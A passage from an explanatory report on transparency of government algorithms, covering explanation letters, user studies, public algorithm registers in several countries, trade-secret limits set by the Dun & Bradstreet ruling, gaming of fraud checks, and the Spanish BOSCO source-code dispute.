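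The partner or grown-up child gets neither the form nor the letter, and may not see a notice on a website. PANELFIT's *Transparency*, guidance from an EU project, describes a case from March 2019 in which the Polish data protection authority fined a company €220,000. The company had copied the details of 5.7 million people from a public register without sending them privacy notices. It argued that a notice on its website was enough, but the authority disagreed, particularly because many of these people did not know the company had their data. The case here is much milder, but the council could still write to the other adults in a household when it first uses their tax records.

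### Drawing where the data goes

A data-flow diagram shows who holds the data and where it moves. In the council's diagram, boxes would stand for the claimant, the tax authority, the council and the supplier, and a label on each arrow would name the data being sent, such as "names, addresses and incomes". Readers could easily see that the data leaves the council, which they might miss in a long paragraph.

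But a diagram like this shows only what happens to data. A claimant also needs to see where a person is involved, so the council should add the officer's check, the nine-day delay and the point where somebody can appeal. It should publish the same information in words for people who use screen readers. Symbols can replace some of the text as the number of data types grows, but PANELFIT recommends them only if readers can understand them without an explanation. A drawing of an eye, for example, could mean that the supplier can see the data or that someone is watching the claimant.

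The writer also has to show uncertainty. Blurring, which Bates and colleagues used in their NHS drawing, attracts attention, but readers may take it for a printing fault or think that the council is hiding something. Dashed lines are ambiguous because some designers use them for plans and others for guesses. The council could use solid arrows for what happens now, dashed arrows for plans, and a blurred box labelled "we do not know whether the supplier keeps a copy". The drawing would need a short key, and the council should ask a few residents what they think each sign means.

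A range is a better way to show an uncertain number. The example fixes the number of missed errors at 100, but a real council would have to estimate it. If the council checked a random sample of 1,000 of the 19,000 unflagged claims and found five errors, it would estimate about 95 errors in total. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 220, so the program may have found between 58% and 91% of all errors. Specialists would want these ranges, while "about 100, but possibly twice as many" would be enough for the public page.

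People may also need pictures to understand how a system reaches its results. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) reports on an algorithm that turns residents' votes into a list of projects to fund. Several participants praised the clear information, but one wanted more illustrations after noticing that some people had not understood that smaller projects needed fewer points than larger ones. People often trusted the process even when their understanding of it was limited, so praise for a notice is weak evidence that people understood it.

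### A disclosure as something people use

Norval, Cornelius and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure by Design*, argue that organisations should design a disclosure as they would an app, starting with what the recipient wants to do. They obtained copies of personal data from 20 popular online services, using the GDPR's right of access or the services' own download tools. Most services supplied several technical files. Some gave dates as long strings of digits or left out units, as in "distance: 5008", and they often put the record of a run and its map coordinates in separate files.

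The researchers then designed a better disclosure for an imaginary app that tracks exercise, plays music and shows adverts. They adapted Document Engineering, a method for organising the documents that businesses exchange, which has six steps:

1. find out who will use the disclosure, what they want from it and what the law requires;
2. sort the data into categories, of which the researchers found 16;
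3. study how existing disclosures arrange the data;
4. join related data, such as a run, its route and the music played;
5. assemble these parts into pages;
6. build the disclosure and keep improving it.

They tested the result on 123 people in the UK, recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. Everyone used both the new pages and a version in the style of the companies' files, in random order and with the same information. They had to find out when they had accepted the terms of service, how far they had run in one session and why the app had shown them a particular advert. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 87.5 for the new pages and 25 for the files. Almost everyone (98%) preferred the new pages. Among people with little technical knowledge, the new pages scored 72.5 and the files 25, counting only the version each person saw first.

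Participants mainly wanted disclosures so they could monitor organisations. When asked to rank their reasons for requesting their data, 64% put checking for unwanted data in their top three. Only 14% did so for moving the data to another service, the purpose that technical files suit best. People also found things to object to in the new pages. Some thought the amount of data was "spooky", and one decided against buying an Apple Watch.

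The files were easy to improve on, so the test doesn't show that these pages were the best possible design. The researchers also recorded how many questions people felt able to answer and how certain they were, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Norval and colleagues recommend also giving people the raw data, because experts can use it to check whether an attractive page leaves out anything awkward.

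### Confidence is a poor measure of understanding

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested explanations for the FCA by looking at what people did with them. They showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on imaginary credit applications, three of which were wrong. Each participant received one of four types of explanation, chosen at random, and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging a decision. These are the approximate shares who judged correctly, and who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision:

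| | All data available to the algorithm | Only the factors it used, and their importance | Parts of both | Parts of both, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Error: wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Error: relied on a single factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Error: ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
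| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who saw the exact rule felt more confident than those who saw only the list of data, but were much worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was faulty. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may make the error harder to spot, or that seeing a rule may encourage people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it makes sense. The experiment did not test these reasons directly. It also had no group without an explanation, and real applicants, who know their own finances, might do better.

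Still, the results support the council's letter. More than nine in ten people in every group spotted wrong data, so claimants are likely to notice if the £260 is wrong. They are less likely to realise that the tool treats irregular earnings badly, because that is a fault in its reasoning. Specialists with the detailed record are better placed to find such faults.

Recent studies don't point to one format that works for everybody. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with the help of AI. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result, generally reduced people's understanding of what was on the screen. Twelve participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to follow, while twelve found them hard to understand. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025),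 even experts, including at least one lawyer, struggled with sample explanations intended to meet the GDPR's requirements.

A writer cannot assume that people understand an explanation because they have just read it. In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), 46 people received an explanation of how a contact-tracing app works, and only 17 scored 70% or more on questions about it.

The council could test its letter the way *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested its explanations. Participants saw an explanation of an AI model's predictions for two sample applicants, answered five questions about each of two new applicants, and only then rated how easy and how detailed the explanation was. The council could show its letter to ten people who have claimed benefits and ask why the payment is late, who will decide, and what they would do if the income figure were wrong. If three of them think the council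 has accused them of fraud, the writer should change the letter and try it on ten new people. Some readers should be people who read little English or never use the internet, since an online panel would miss them. Ten readers are too few to measure how many claimants will understand the letter, but enough to reveal its worst faults.

### Designers want examples

Many designers would need help to give such an account. Schor and colleagues studied designers' views of IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from an international engineering association. The standard sets levels of transparency for users from 0 (almost none) to 5 (a continuous explanation that adapts to the user). Level 1 requires accessible information about how a system works, level 2 interactive training material, and level 3 a brief explanation of what the system has just done.

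The researchers surveyed 40 people who design, build or manage algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of these three levels in one of the standard's scenarios, about credit scoring or the moderation of online videos. Four thought the level was appropriate, eleven accepted it with conditions, and seven rejected it. One interviewee pointed out that a malicious engineer could comply with level 1 by choosing whichever true reason for refusing a loan was likely to cause the most offence.

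Most survey respondents thought transparency for users was important, but 24 of the 40 named lack of time as an obstacle to reaching the standard's levels, and 18 named conflicts with other priorities. The interviewees design what users see, and 18 of the 22 did not use standards for this work.

The study used a draft of the standard in late 2021, and most participants were in France or elsewhere in Europe and were recruited through the main author's networks. It shows what designers think of the levels but not whether the levels help users. Training material might be useful even though designers dislike the idea.

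The designers' request for examples is easier to act on. One interviewee understood every word of the standard but could not connect it to their own work. The standard's publishers could print a bad notice next to a good one for an ordinary case, such as a late benefit payment.

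## What do public registers of algorithms reveal?

A government may have hundreds of data-based systems, and algorithm registers, like the one with the Avola entry, are meant to help outsiders find them. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. The British government published the ATRS in November 2021, and the Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites one count of 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024 and another of 34 registers in the European Union.

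Governments have adopted AI faster than they have set up registers of its uses. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three reported a compulsory repository of uses, and ten more had a voluntary one.

### From a department's list to a published record

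A British department preparing ATRS records first maps the algorithmic tools it uses, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It then decides which ones need a record. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a tool needs one if it deals directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect people. Sorting or scoring cases for an official can count as significant influence, so a department can't omit a tool just because a human makes the final decision.

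The duty begins when a tool reaches its pilot. The department fills in the template, removes details it could refuse to release under freedom of information law, and publishes the record on GOV.UK. If it later stops using the tool, it should mark the record as retired.

Whether a program needs a record depends on how a department uses it. A program that turns handwriting into text doesn't need one if it is used to digitise an archive. It probably does if it is used to read paper application forms, because misreading handwriting could harm some people's applications. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the department to decide whether its own tools need a record.

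The template's detailed tier has fields for the tool's owner and supplier, the reasons for using it, the alternatives, how staff use its output, routes of appeal, the models and data, and the risks. Version 4, released in May 2025, separates the data developers used to build a model from the data the tool processes in everyday use. Readers of the GOV.UK One Login record need that distinction, because the record has much more on the everyday data than on the development data.

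### 157 records out of an unknown total

The government announced on 6 February 2024 that departments would have to use the ATRS, and it published the scope of the duty on 17 December 2024. A minister later dated the duty to February 2024, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), but *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, dates it to 2025.

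Making the standard compulsory evidently led public bodies to publish more records. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service counted 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, so public bodies had published only six in the first two and a half years. The total reached 125 by April 2026 and 157 by 23 November 2026.

According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, departments also met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year. Coverage is limited because departments drew up their own lists and the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments. Outsiders have no independent count of tools to compare with the 157.

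When an MP asked in early 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). But the ATRS was never a full inventory, and in November 2026 a minister confirmed that the government does not centrally track which models departments use. If researchers found a serious fault in a popular model, officials would presumably have to ask each department whether it was affected.

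The ATRS deliberately excludes some uses. Civil servants who use an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise their own meetings do not need to publish a record, though the public could suffer if a minister relied on a faulty summary. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports on a freedom of information request to the Ministry of Defence, which leaves staff to verify AI output themselves. Publishing a record for every meeting would be absurd, but a department could reasonably publish one general statement about how its staff use such assistants.

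More seriously, the duty covers only central government. Councils and other local bodies may publish records, and a few do. Camden Council in London has published one for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind with their rent. But an English council could use a similar tool, or one that helps decide benefit claims, without publishing anything in the repository. The government has said it intends to extend the duty to the wider public sector.

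### Missing fields and empty fields

Das and Guha compared the contents of 8,368 such records, covering 72 countries. They searched for registers in June and July 2026 and left out those belonging to a single city or agency. Each register had its own columns, so they matched the columns to 23 common fields, such as the responsible organisation, procurement and a public contact.

Information can be missing because a register has no field for it, which Das and Guha call structural omission, or because an agency has left the field blank, which they call reporting omission. A government can fix structural omission by changing its template, but to fix reporting omission it has to press its agencies to fill in the fields. A determined reader can ask about a blank field, but if a register has no field for appeals, many readers won't notice that the information is missing.

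The paper gives the number of registers as 17. But three of its 17 national sources had no dataset that the researchers could use, and adding two international collections to the other 14 makes 16. This also fits the 120 pairs of registers that they compared. By their coding, nearly all the registers identify and describe systems, but very few have fields that would help someone challenge one:

| Field | Registers that have it |
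|---|---|
| System name | All |
| Responsible organisation | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage, such as pilot or in use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Outside evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| How to appeal | 1 (US) |

This coding probably understates what British records contain, since the ATRS template has fields for both appeals and risks. Das and Guha may have worked from summary data instead of the full text. They found the British records almost 100% complete, which would be surprising for a template with around fifty fields. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what is easy to collect from registers than of everything on the registers' pages. Easily collected information still matters because few researchers or journalists have time to open thousands of records one by one.

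Agencies often leave fields blank. Of 187 combinations of a register and a field, 115 (61.5%) had an entry for every eligible record, while 24 (12.8%) had entries for fewer than half. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies completed only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's register had only five fields, and all were complete.

Ranking registers by completeness would put Argentina first and the United States last, even though an average American record would have 11 or 12 completed fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine one. A government could get a perfect score by deleting its most difficult questions. Rankings should therefore take into account how many fields a register has, as well as how many are left blank.

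Registers also tend to list systems late. Of the records that gave a stage, 49.5% described systems in use, 26.9% described systems in development, and only 0.3% described planned systems. Registers therefore provide little of the early disclosure that Bates and colleagues propose. There may still be time to object to a system in development, but by then the agency has usually spent money on it.

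Britain's official register of algorithms probably omitted many of the uses listed in another collection. The register had 133 records when Das and Guha collected them, and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, had 135 for the UK. The researchers could confirm only six matches, though they may have missed others because different sources can give one system different names or treat several tools as one.

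The total number of records is a poor measure of openness because countries have different rules about what belongs on the list. The American inventory had 3,611 records, 14.6% of them from NASA alone, and the Dutch register had 1,507. These totals do not show that Britain hides thousands of systems.

### Germany's empty assessment fields

Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues audited the two closest substitutes. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities", or MaKI) lists AI in public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a platform for research and industry, listed 1,305 AI projects when the researchers extracted its data. They based checklists on the goals of a 2025 proposal for a national register, written by a researcher named Lorenz and published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled,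 unfulfilled or impossible for an outsider to assess.

The most telling gaps were in MaKI's fields for data protection impact assessments, the studies that organisations must carry out before high-risk uses of personal data. These fields were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. The fields on fundamental rights had only occasional entries. An outsider can't tell whether the agencies skipped the assessments, didn't need them or kept them private. Adding an option for "not required, because" would separate these cases with little extra work.

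MaKI began in January 2025 with 46 applications in use. By May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and another 205 being planned or decommissioned. Agencies contribute voluntarily, and the researchers found no systems from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police. They consider this suspicious because of credible reports of AI in law enforcement, although the example they link to concerns a state police force. The public cannot comment on individual entries on either platform.

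These platforms are easy to criticise. MaKI calls itself a central transparency register, but it is also meant to help agencies share and reuse software. The other platform was never a list of government systems, so it is unsurprising that it fails as one. The checklist also weights every item equally, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing discussion of fundamental rights, and the total number of failures means little. The blank assessment fields are still a real weakness.

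### What Dutch watchdogs and officials got out of a register

The Dutch have more experience of registers, and Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people who use them professionally and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that develop registers, and others for oversight authorities or societal watchdogs. Slides in Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023), *AI Registers for Public Organizations*, apparently from an earlier stage of the study, list 20 interviews: six with managers, seven with oversight authorities and seven with watchdogs. The intended users of the information were therefore well represented.

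They did not find the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen also found that public organisations chose selectively what to disclose. Peljto and colleagues cite the study's findings that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Even an entry that mentions an assessment may not help much, as the "yes" in the Avola entry showed.

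But registration seemed useful inside organisations. To complete an entry, civil servants had to consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a potential disciplining effect and concludes that registers are currently "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not a meaningful tool for transparency. Peljto and colleagues cite similar findings from case studies of six Dutch public organisations.

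This result is encouraging but modest. Officials who run a register may overstate its benefits, and interviews cannot measure how often it changes anything. A count of the systems that officials corrected or abandoned while preparing entries would be better evidence. The effect would also be weakest in municipalities that register nothing, where it might do the most good, because officials there never have to think about these questions.

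A government should publish its register even if the main benefit is internal. Officials have more reason to answer carefully if an ombudsman or a journalist might read the entry, and outsiders can't improve a template they never see. The watchdogs' complaints are a good argument for publishing more, starting with the assessments.

The Dutch register has kept growing since these interviews. The interior ministry hopes to reach 1,600 published descriptions in 2026 and to improve their quality, according to NL Digital Government. More entries will help people discover systems, but judging by Nieuwenhuizen's evidence, oversight bodies would benefit more from better ones.

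### One statement for a whole agency

Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement, which describes the agency's use of AI in general instead of listing each system. University of Sydney researchers checked how well agencies complied, and their centre, ADM+S, summarised the results in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

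Very few statements had the clear, direct link that the government's Digital Transformation Agency recommends. The researchers also identified 30 public bodies that might be subject to the policy but for which they could find no statement. The agency considers those bodies outside the policy, so the missing statements do not amount to 30 breaches. The disagreement shows why the researchers want an explicit list of the bodies the policy covers. Without one, a citizen who can't find a statement doesn't know whether the body has broken the rules, has no duty to publish or has published it somewhere hard to find. The researchers also recommend publishing all the statements in one place.

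An agency can follow the rules without disclosing much. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*, a page on a website that compares successive versions of the statements, lists the eight elements that the standard requires, including the agency's intentions, types of use, any use that the public deals with, monitoring and a contact. The health agency's statement contained all eight, but none of them requires an agency to publish an error rate or name the data that a system uses. The Sydney researchers want the government to revise the standard so that agencies cannot satisfy it with empty formalities.

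Some statements contain useful details. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* shows that the department expanded its statement in February 2026 to name the tools its staff use, including Otter AI for transcription. The department also stated that its AI did not deal directly with the public or significantly affect individuals. A journalist or claimant can check such a specific promise against what happens later more easily than a general commitment to responsible AI.

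Statements also go out of date. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the regulator for privacy and freedom of information, used to state that it did not use AI for any of its functions. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records that the office rewrote the statement on 23 October 2026. The new version has a row of Xs in place of the date of its last update. It discloses that the office uses AI in service delivery, public advice and case management, and commits the office not to use AI for statutory decisions.

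The old statement may have been true when the office published it, and the tracker can't show when the office began using AI. But because the tracker had kept the old text, readers could see how much had changed. The tracker uses an AI model to summarise the differences, so a careful reader should check the wording itself. Governments could make such changes easier to follow by keeping and dating every version of a record.

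### Were the first registers full of harmless systems?

The best-known criticism of registers is that organisations list only what is unlikely to cause trouble. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) examined the first registers, from Helsinki and Amsterdam. Helsinki listed five systems, mostly chatbots. Amsterdam listed three, for automating parking checks, sorting complaints about public spaces and detecting illegal holiday lets. Cath and Jansen call the eight entries "largely uncontentious" and point out that neither city listed any system used in policing or welfare, where algorithms had done some of their worst harm.

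They were responding to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers as a way to make AI a normal public utility. They feared that a list of harmless examples would make AI look normal and distract people from asking whether a city should use it at all. They also doubted that cities would later add their most sensitive systems, because inclusion was voluntary and the omissions suited those in power.

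Eight entries are weak evidence for a general rule, and one of them was not so harmless. The holiday-let algorithm estimated how likely people were to be renting out their homes illegally, which could lead to a visit from an inspector. Later registers also cover some sensitive subjects. The Avola entry concerns welfare benefits, and the British repository includes a face check and a tool for finding tenants in arrears. The repository also has a record for a system that few people are likely to find threatening, the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer.

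Two of Cath and Jansen's other observations have held up better. First, Amsterdam's register covered only the city's own systems, so it had an entry for a crowd-monitoring experiment but not for police trials of facial recognition in the same locations. A resident who wanted to know which systems monitored a particular street would have needed several registers, some of which did not exist. Second, the city removed two entries from the register's homepage between January and August 2021 without a clear explanation, including one for monitoring whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. The British rule about marking records as retired is better, because people may need to know about a system after it has stopped operating.

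### The EU database and its non-public section

Their criticism still applies most strongly to policing. The EU's AI Act provides for a mostly public database of high-risk AI systems, but Peljto and colleagues explain that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. People facing deportation therefore won't be able to look up an AI system used to assess their case, even if its provider has registered it correctly.

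The non-public section still lets authorities see things they might otherwise miss, and the police have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. But the EU could safely tell the public something about the hidden entries, such as how many there are for each country and broad purpose. A parliament would then know how many systems to ask about.

Peljto and colleagues found no working public database in their February 2026 evaluation. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the kinds of system in this database until December 2027 at the latest. The database is therefore unlikely to fill the gaps in national registers soon, and some gaps will remain once it opens.

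### Systems that do not count as AI

A register of "AI" can also miss harmful systems because of how it defines the term. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 list linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI, according to Peljto and colleagues. These are ordinary statistical techniques for predicting a number or the probability of an outcome, and an agency could easily use one to score people for fraud. Expert systems, which apply rules that encode specialists' knowledge, do count as AI under the guidelines. An official could probably argue either way about whether a rule-based benefits tool belonged in the database.

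Simple rules can cause serious harm. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated false debts for benefit claimants. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have under-reported their income. Because the calculation was little more than division, an Australian agency might truthfully leave such a scheme out of its AI transparency statement.

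British and Dutch registers are better in this respect because they cover algorithms more generally. The Dutch city could easily have left out the Avola entry if it had listed only software that learns from data. The British definition includes statistical models, but it refers to "complex" algorithms, so it may not cover a scheme like Robodebt. A definition based on consequences would be safer, so that registers include any calculation that can stop someone's benefits, however simple.

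### Registers of data uses

Even a perfect algorithm register would omit many of the data systems that people care about. For example, a register need not list companies' access to health records in the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, because an organisation can give access without using an algorithm to make any decision.

A register of data uses can cover such cases, because each entry describes a flow of data instead of a piece of software. NHS England publishes one for the data it releases to other organisations, listing the recipients, the data, the purpose and the legal basis. A patient can use it to check whether a company has received hospital records, and a journalist can look for patterns across many agreements. But a register of releases may leave out a supplier that works on data inside an NHS system, because the supplier has not received the data for its own use. For something like the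 Data Store, patients would also need a list of suppliers and the data each can see.

The Digital Economy Act register serves a similar purpose for some data exchanges between British public bodies. It includes the agreement under which HMRC and GOV.UK One Login exchange data, while the technical description of One Login's face check is in the ATRS repository. Anyone trying to understand the whole identity check would have to find both records and realise that they are related. Departments could help by linking the two records and using the same name for the system in each. They could also use that name in the letters and on the screens that people see, so that people with questions know what to search for.

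## How far can commercial secrecy, gaming and security limit disclosure?

Organisations leave details they consider sensitive out of even well-linked records. They usually argue that competitors would profit from the details, that people would use them to game the system, or that attackers would use them to break in. Any of these can be a good reason, but each depends on different facts and justifies withholding different details.

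| Reason for secrecy | What would have to be true | Details it may cover | Details it rarely covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors would profit | The information is secret and has commercial value for that reason | Exact weights, code, training methods | The tool's purpose, the supplier's name |
| People would game the system | They could cheaply change what the tool measures without deserving a different result | Thresholds, warning signs | Error rates, how to appeal |
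| Attackers would break in | The information would help them exploit a weakness that the organisation has not fixed | Network design, unrepaired faults | Eligibility rules, who makes the decision |

Gaming a system is easy to confuse with attacking it. Someone who games a benefits tool fills in the ordinary form in a way that escapes a check, while an attacker gets into computers they have no right to use. Knowing that the tool ignores small differences in income would help someone game it but would not help an attacker break in.

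### What makes a detail a trade secret?

Information is a trade secret under EU law if it meets three conditions, which appear in the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). People in the trade must not generally know it or be able to obtain it easily, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

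A credit-scoring company's exact weights could meet all three conditions, but the maximum value of iProov's contract for GOV.UK One Login could not, because the trade press has reported it. Error rates are harder to judge. A supplier might lose customers by publishing a high error rate, but a competitor could hardly use that figure to build a better product, so the argument for keeping it secret is weaker.

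Copyright prohibits copying a program without permission, but it does not make the program secret, any more than it makes a published novel secret.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a detail meets the three conditions without seeing it. If a company could decide this for itself, it could end any dispute over disclosure by calling the detail a trade secret.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

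An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the Court of Justice calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. According to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, it considered the calculation logic and its exact data sources secret.

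CK had learned very little. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK went to court again, and the Viennese judges asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose to her.

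The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this is a right to an explanation. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how it reached the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, however complex the system is. The court reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR right to contest such decisions without knowing the reasons for them.

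The court ruled that an organisation cannot comply by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation.

Suppose a lender starts with 600 points, adds twice the applicant's age, subtracts 45 for each time they moved home in the last three years, and requires a score of 610. A 30-year-old with two moves scores 570 and is refused. Some applicants could use this formula, but a real one may have hundreds of variables. It would be better to tell the applicant, "Our records show that you moved home twice in the last three years. With one move, you would have passed." An applicant who has moved only once can then see that the records are wrong.

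The Court of Justice suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough in a case like CK's. This kind of explanation reveals much less than the formula, although a large group of applicants could work out some of the weights by comparing their letters. The FCA's credit experiment supports the court's doubts about formulas, but explanations of this kind can confuse people too.

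An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A specialist could use this material to check whether the company was telling the truth. A plain explanation doesn't allow that check, so somebody still needs to see the technical material.

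### Who decides whether a secret outweighs an explanation?

An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice requires the regulator or court to weigh the interests case by case, and the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow a country to fix the outcome in advance.

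This compromise is sensible, but the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An officer makes the final decision when the invented council uses its benefits tool, so the council could argue that claimants have no such right, even though the tool alone determines whose payment is late. CK's case was also very slow. More than five years after the Austrian court ruled for her, judges were still working out what she should be told about a €10 contract.

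The law is also changing. The judgment interprets the GDPR as it stood in February 2025, and the European Commission has since proposed amendments to the regulation. British courts do not have to follow the judgment, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's rules on automated decisions. The Act still requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest those decisions. British organisations should check the current rules rather than assume that CK's rights apply unchanged.

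Individual rights can also help a group. *Meaningful Transparency through Data Rights* (Naudts, Dewitte and Ausloos, 2022) describes how a court in Amsterdam ordered the taxi platforms Uber and Ola in March 2021 to be more open about how they score and profile drivers. A driver who learns only their own score may not know if it is unusual, but drivers who compare scores have a better chance of noticing a pattern and negotiating about it.

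### When can people game a fraud check?

The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to gaming only under certain conditions. People must be able to change whatever the system measures, and they must gain more from the change than they lose by making it. They must also learn something from the disclosure that they could not easily have guessed.

Even then, the change may be harmless or welcome. A borrower who pays off a debt to improve a credit score really has become a safer borrower. Gaming does damage when the score improves but what it is supposed to measure does not.

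The hypothetical council's tool, which compares claimants' stated income with tax records, is a good test case. Suppose it also ignores differences of less than £20 a week and treats forms sent after midnight as riskier.

| Detail | Could a dishonest claimant use it? | What the council should do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool uses employers' tax records | Hardly, since claimants cannot change the records | Publish it |
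| Seven in ten flagged claims are correct | No | Publish it |
| Officers also check some unflagged claims at random | No, and it may deter fraud | Publish it |
| The tool ignores differences under £20 a week | Yes, by hiding £19 | Show it only to auditors and a few councillors |
| Forms sent after midnight count as riskier | Yes, by waiting until morning | Show it to the same people, and ask them whether it is fair |

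The council has good reason to keep the £20 threshold secret. If 200 of the 20,000 claimants used it to hide £19 a week each, together they would conceal almost £200,000 of income a year. The council could reduce the damage by changing the threshold from time to time, but it would still be foolish to print it on the form.

The council has less reason to hide the tool's comparison of claims with tax records. Someone who works for cash might realise that the tool does not detect those wages, but they probably knew that already. Honest claimants who learn about the comparison can correct their figures before sending the form, as the council wants.

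The midnight rule is easy to game because it has so little to do with honesty. A cheat only has to wait until morning, but someone who works late shifts may fill in the form at night and have their payment delayed. Keeping the rule secret would make it harder for cheats to avoid, but also harder for anyone else to point out that it is unfair. An organisation that says a rule would be easy to game should therefore also ask whether the rule is any good.

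Explaining individual decisions can also reveal a system's thresholds. If the council told flagged claimants, "We would not have checked your claim if the difference had been under £20", they would all learn the threshold. The council's letter avoids this by giving the two income figures but not the threshold.

The British government takes a similar view in its guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). It accepts that a malicious user might change their behaviour to avoid a fraud warning, but says public bodies can usually manage this risk by giving less detail about the technology and data. They may still be able to explain safely how the tool fits into the overall decision. An organisation that wants to withhold more should have evidence that people have gamed its system or a similar one, not just a precautionary worry like most of those Veale heard.

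### BOSCO and the right to see the code

A Spanish case tested claims about security and intellectual property against the public's right to information. Anyone can use this right, even if no system has made a decision about them.

BOSCO is a program that checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters details about the applicant and their household, and the program returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. This keeps some of the applicant's private data from the company. But if BOSCO finds an applicant ineligible, it gives no reasons, and the applicant has no other way to get them.

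Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked for the source code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which hears complaints about access to information, decided that the ministry should release the technical specification, the test results and other documents about how BOSCO worked, but not the code. Civio lost in court in 2021 and again in 2024.

Civio revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were denying the discount to people who qualified for it, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. It told the courts that the program wrongly refused some widows and made large families give a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio evidently found these errors without the code, so people can learn a lot from complaints and less sensitive documents. But it could not tell whether there were other errors.

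The government argued mainly that disclosing the code would create security risks. Its technical expert warned that attackers could search the code for an unknown flaw and use it to read applicants' incomes or find out who had a disability. They might also reach other government databases or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports that the Audiencia Nacional, which heard the 2024 appeal, accepted these warnings.

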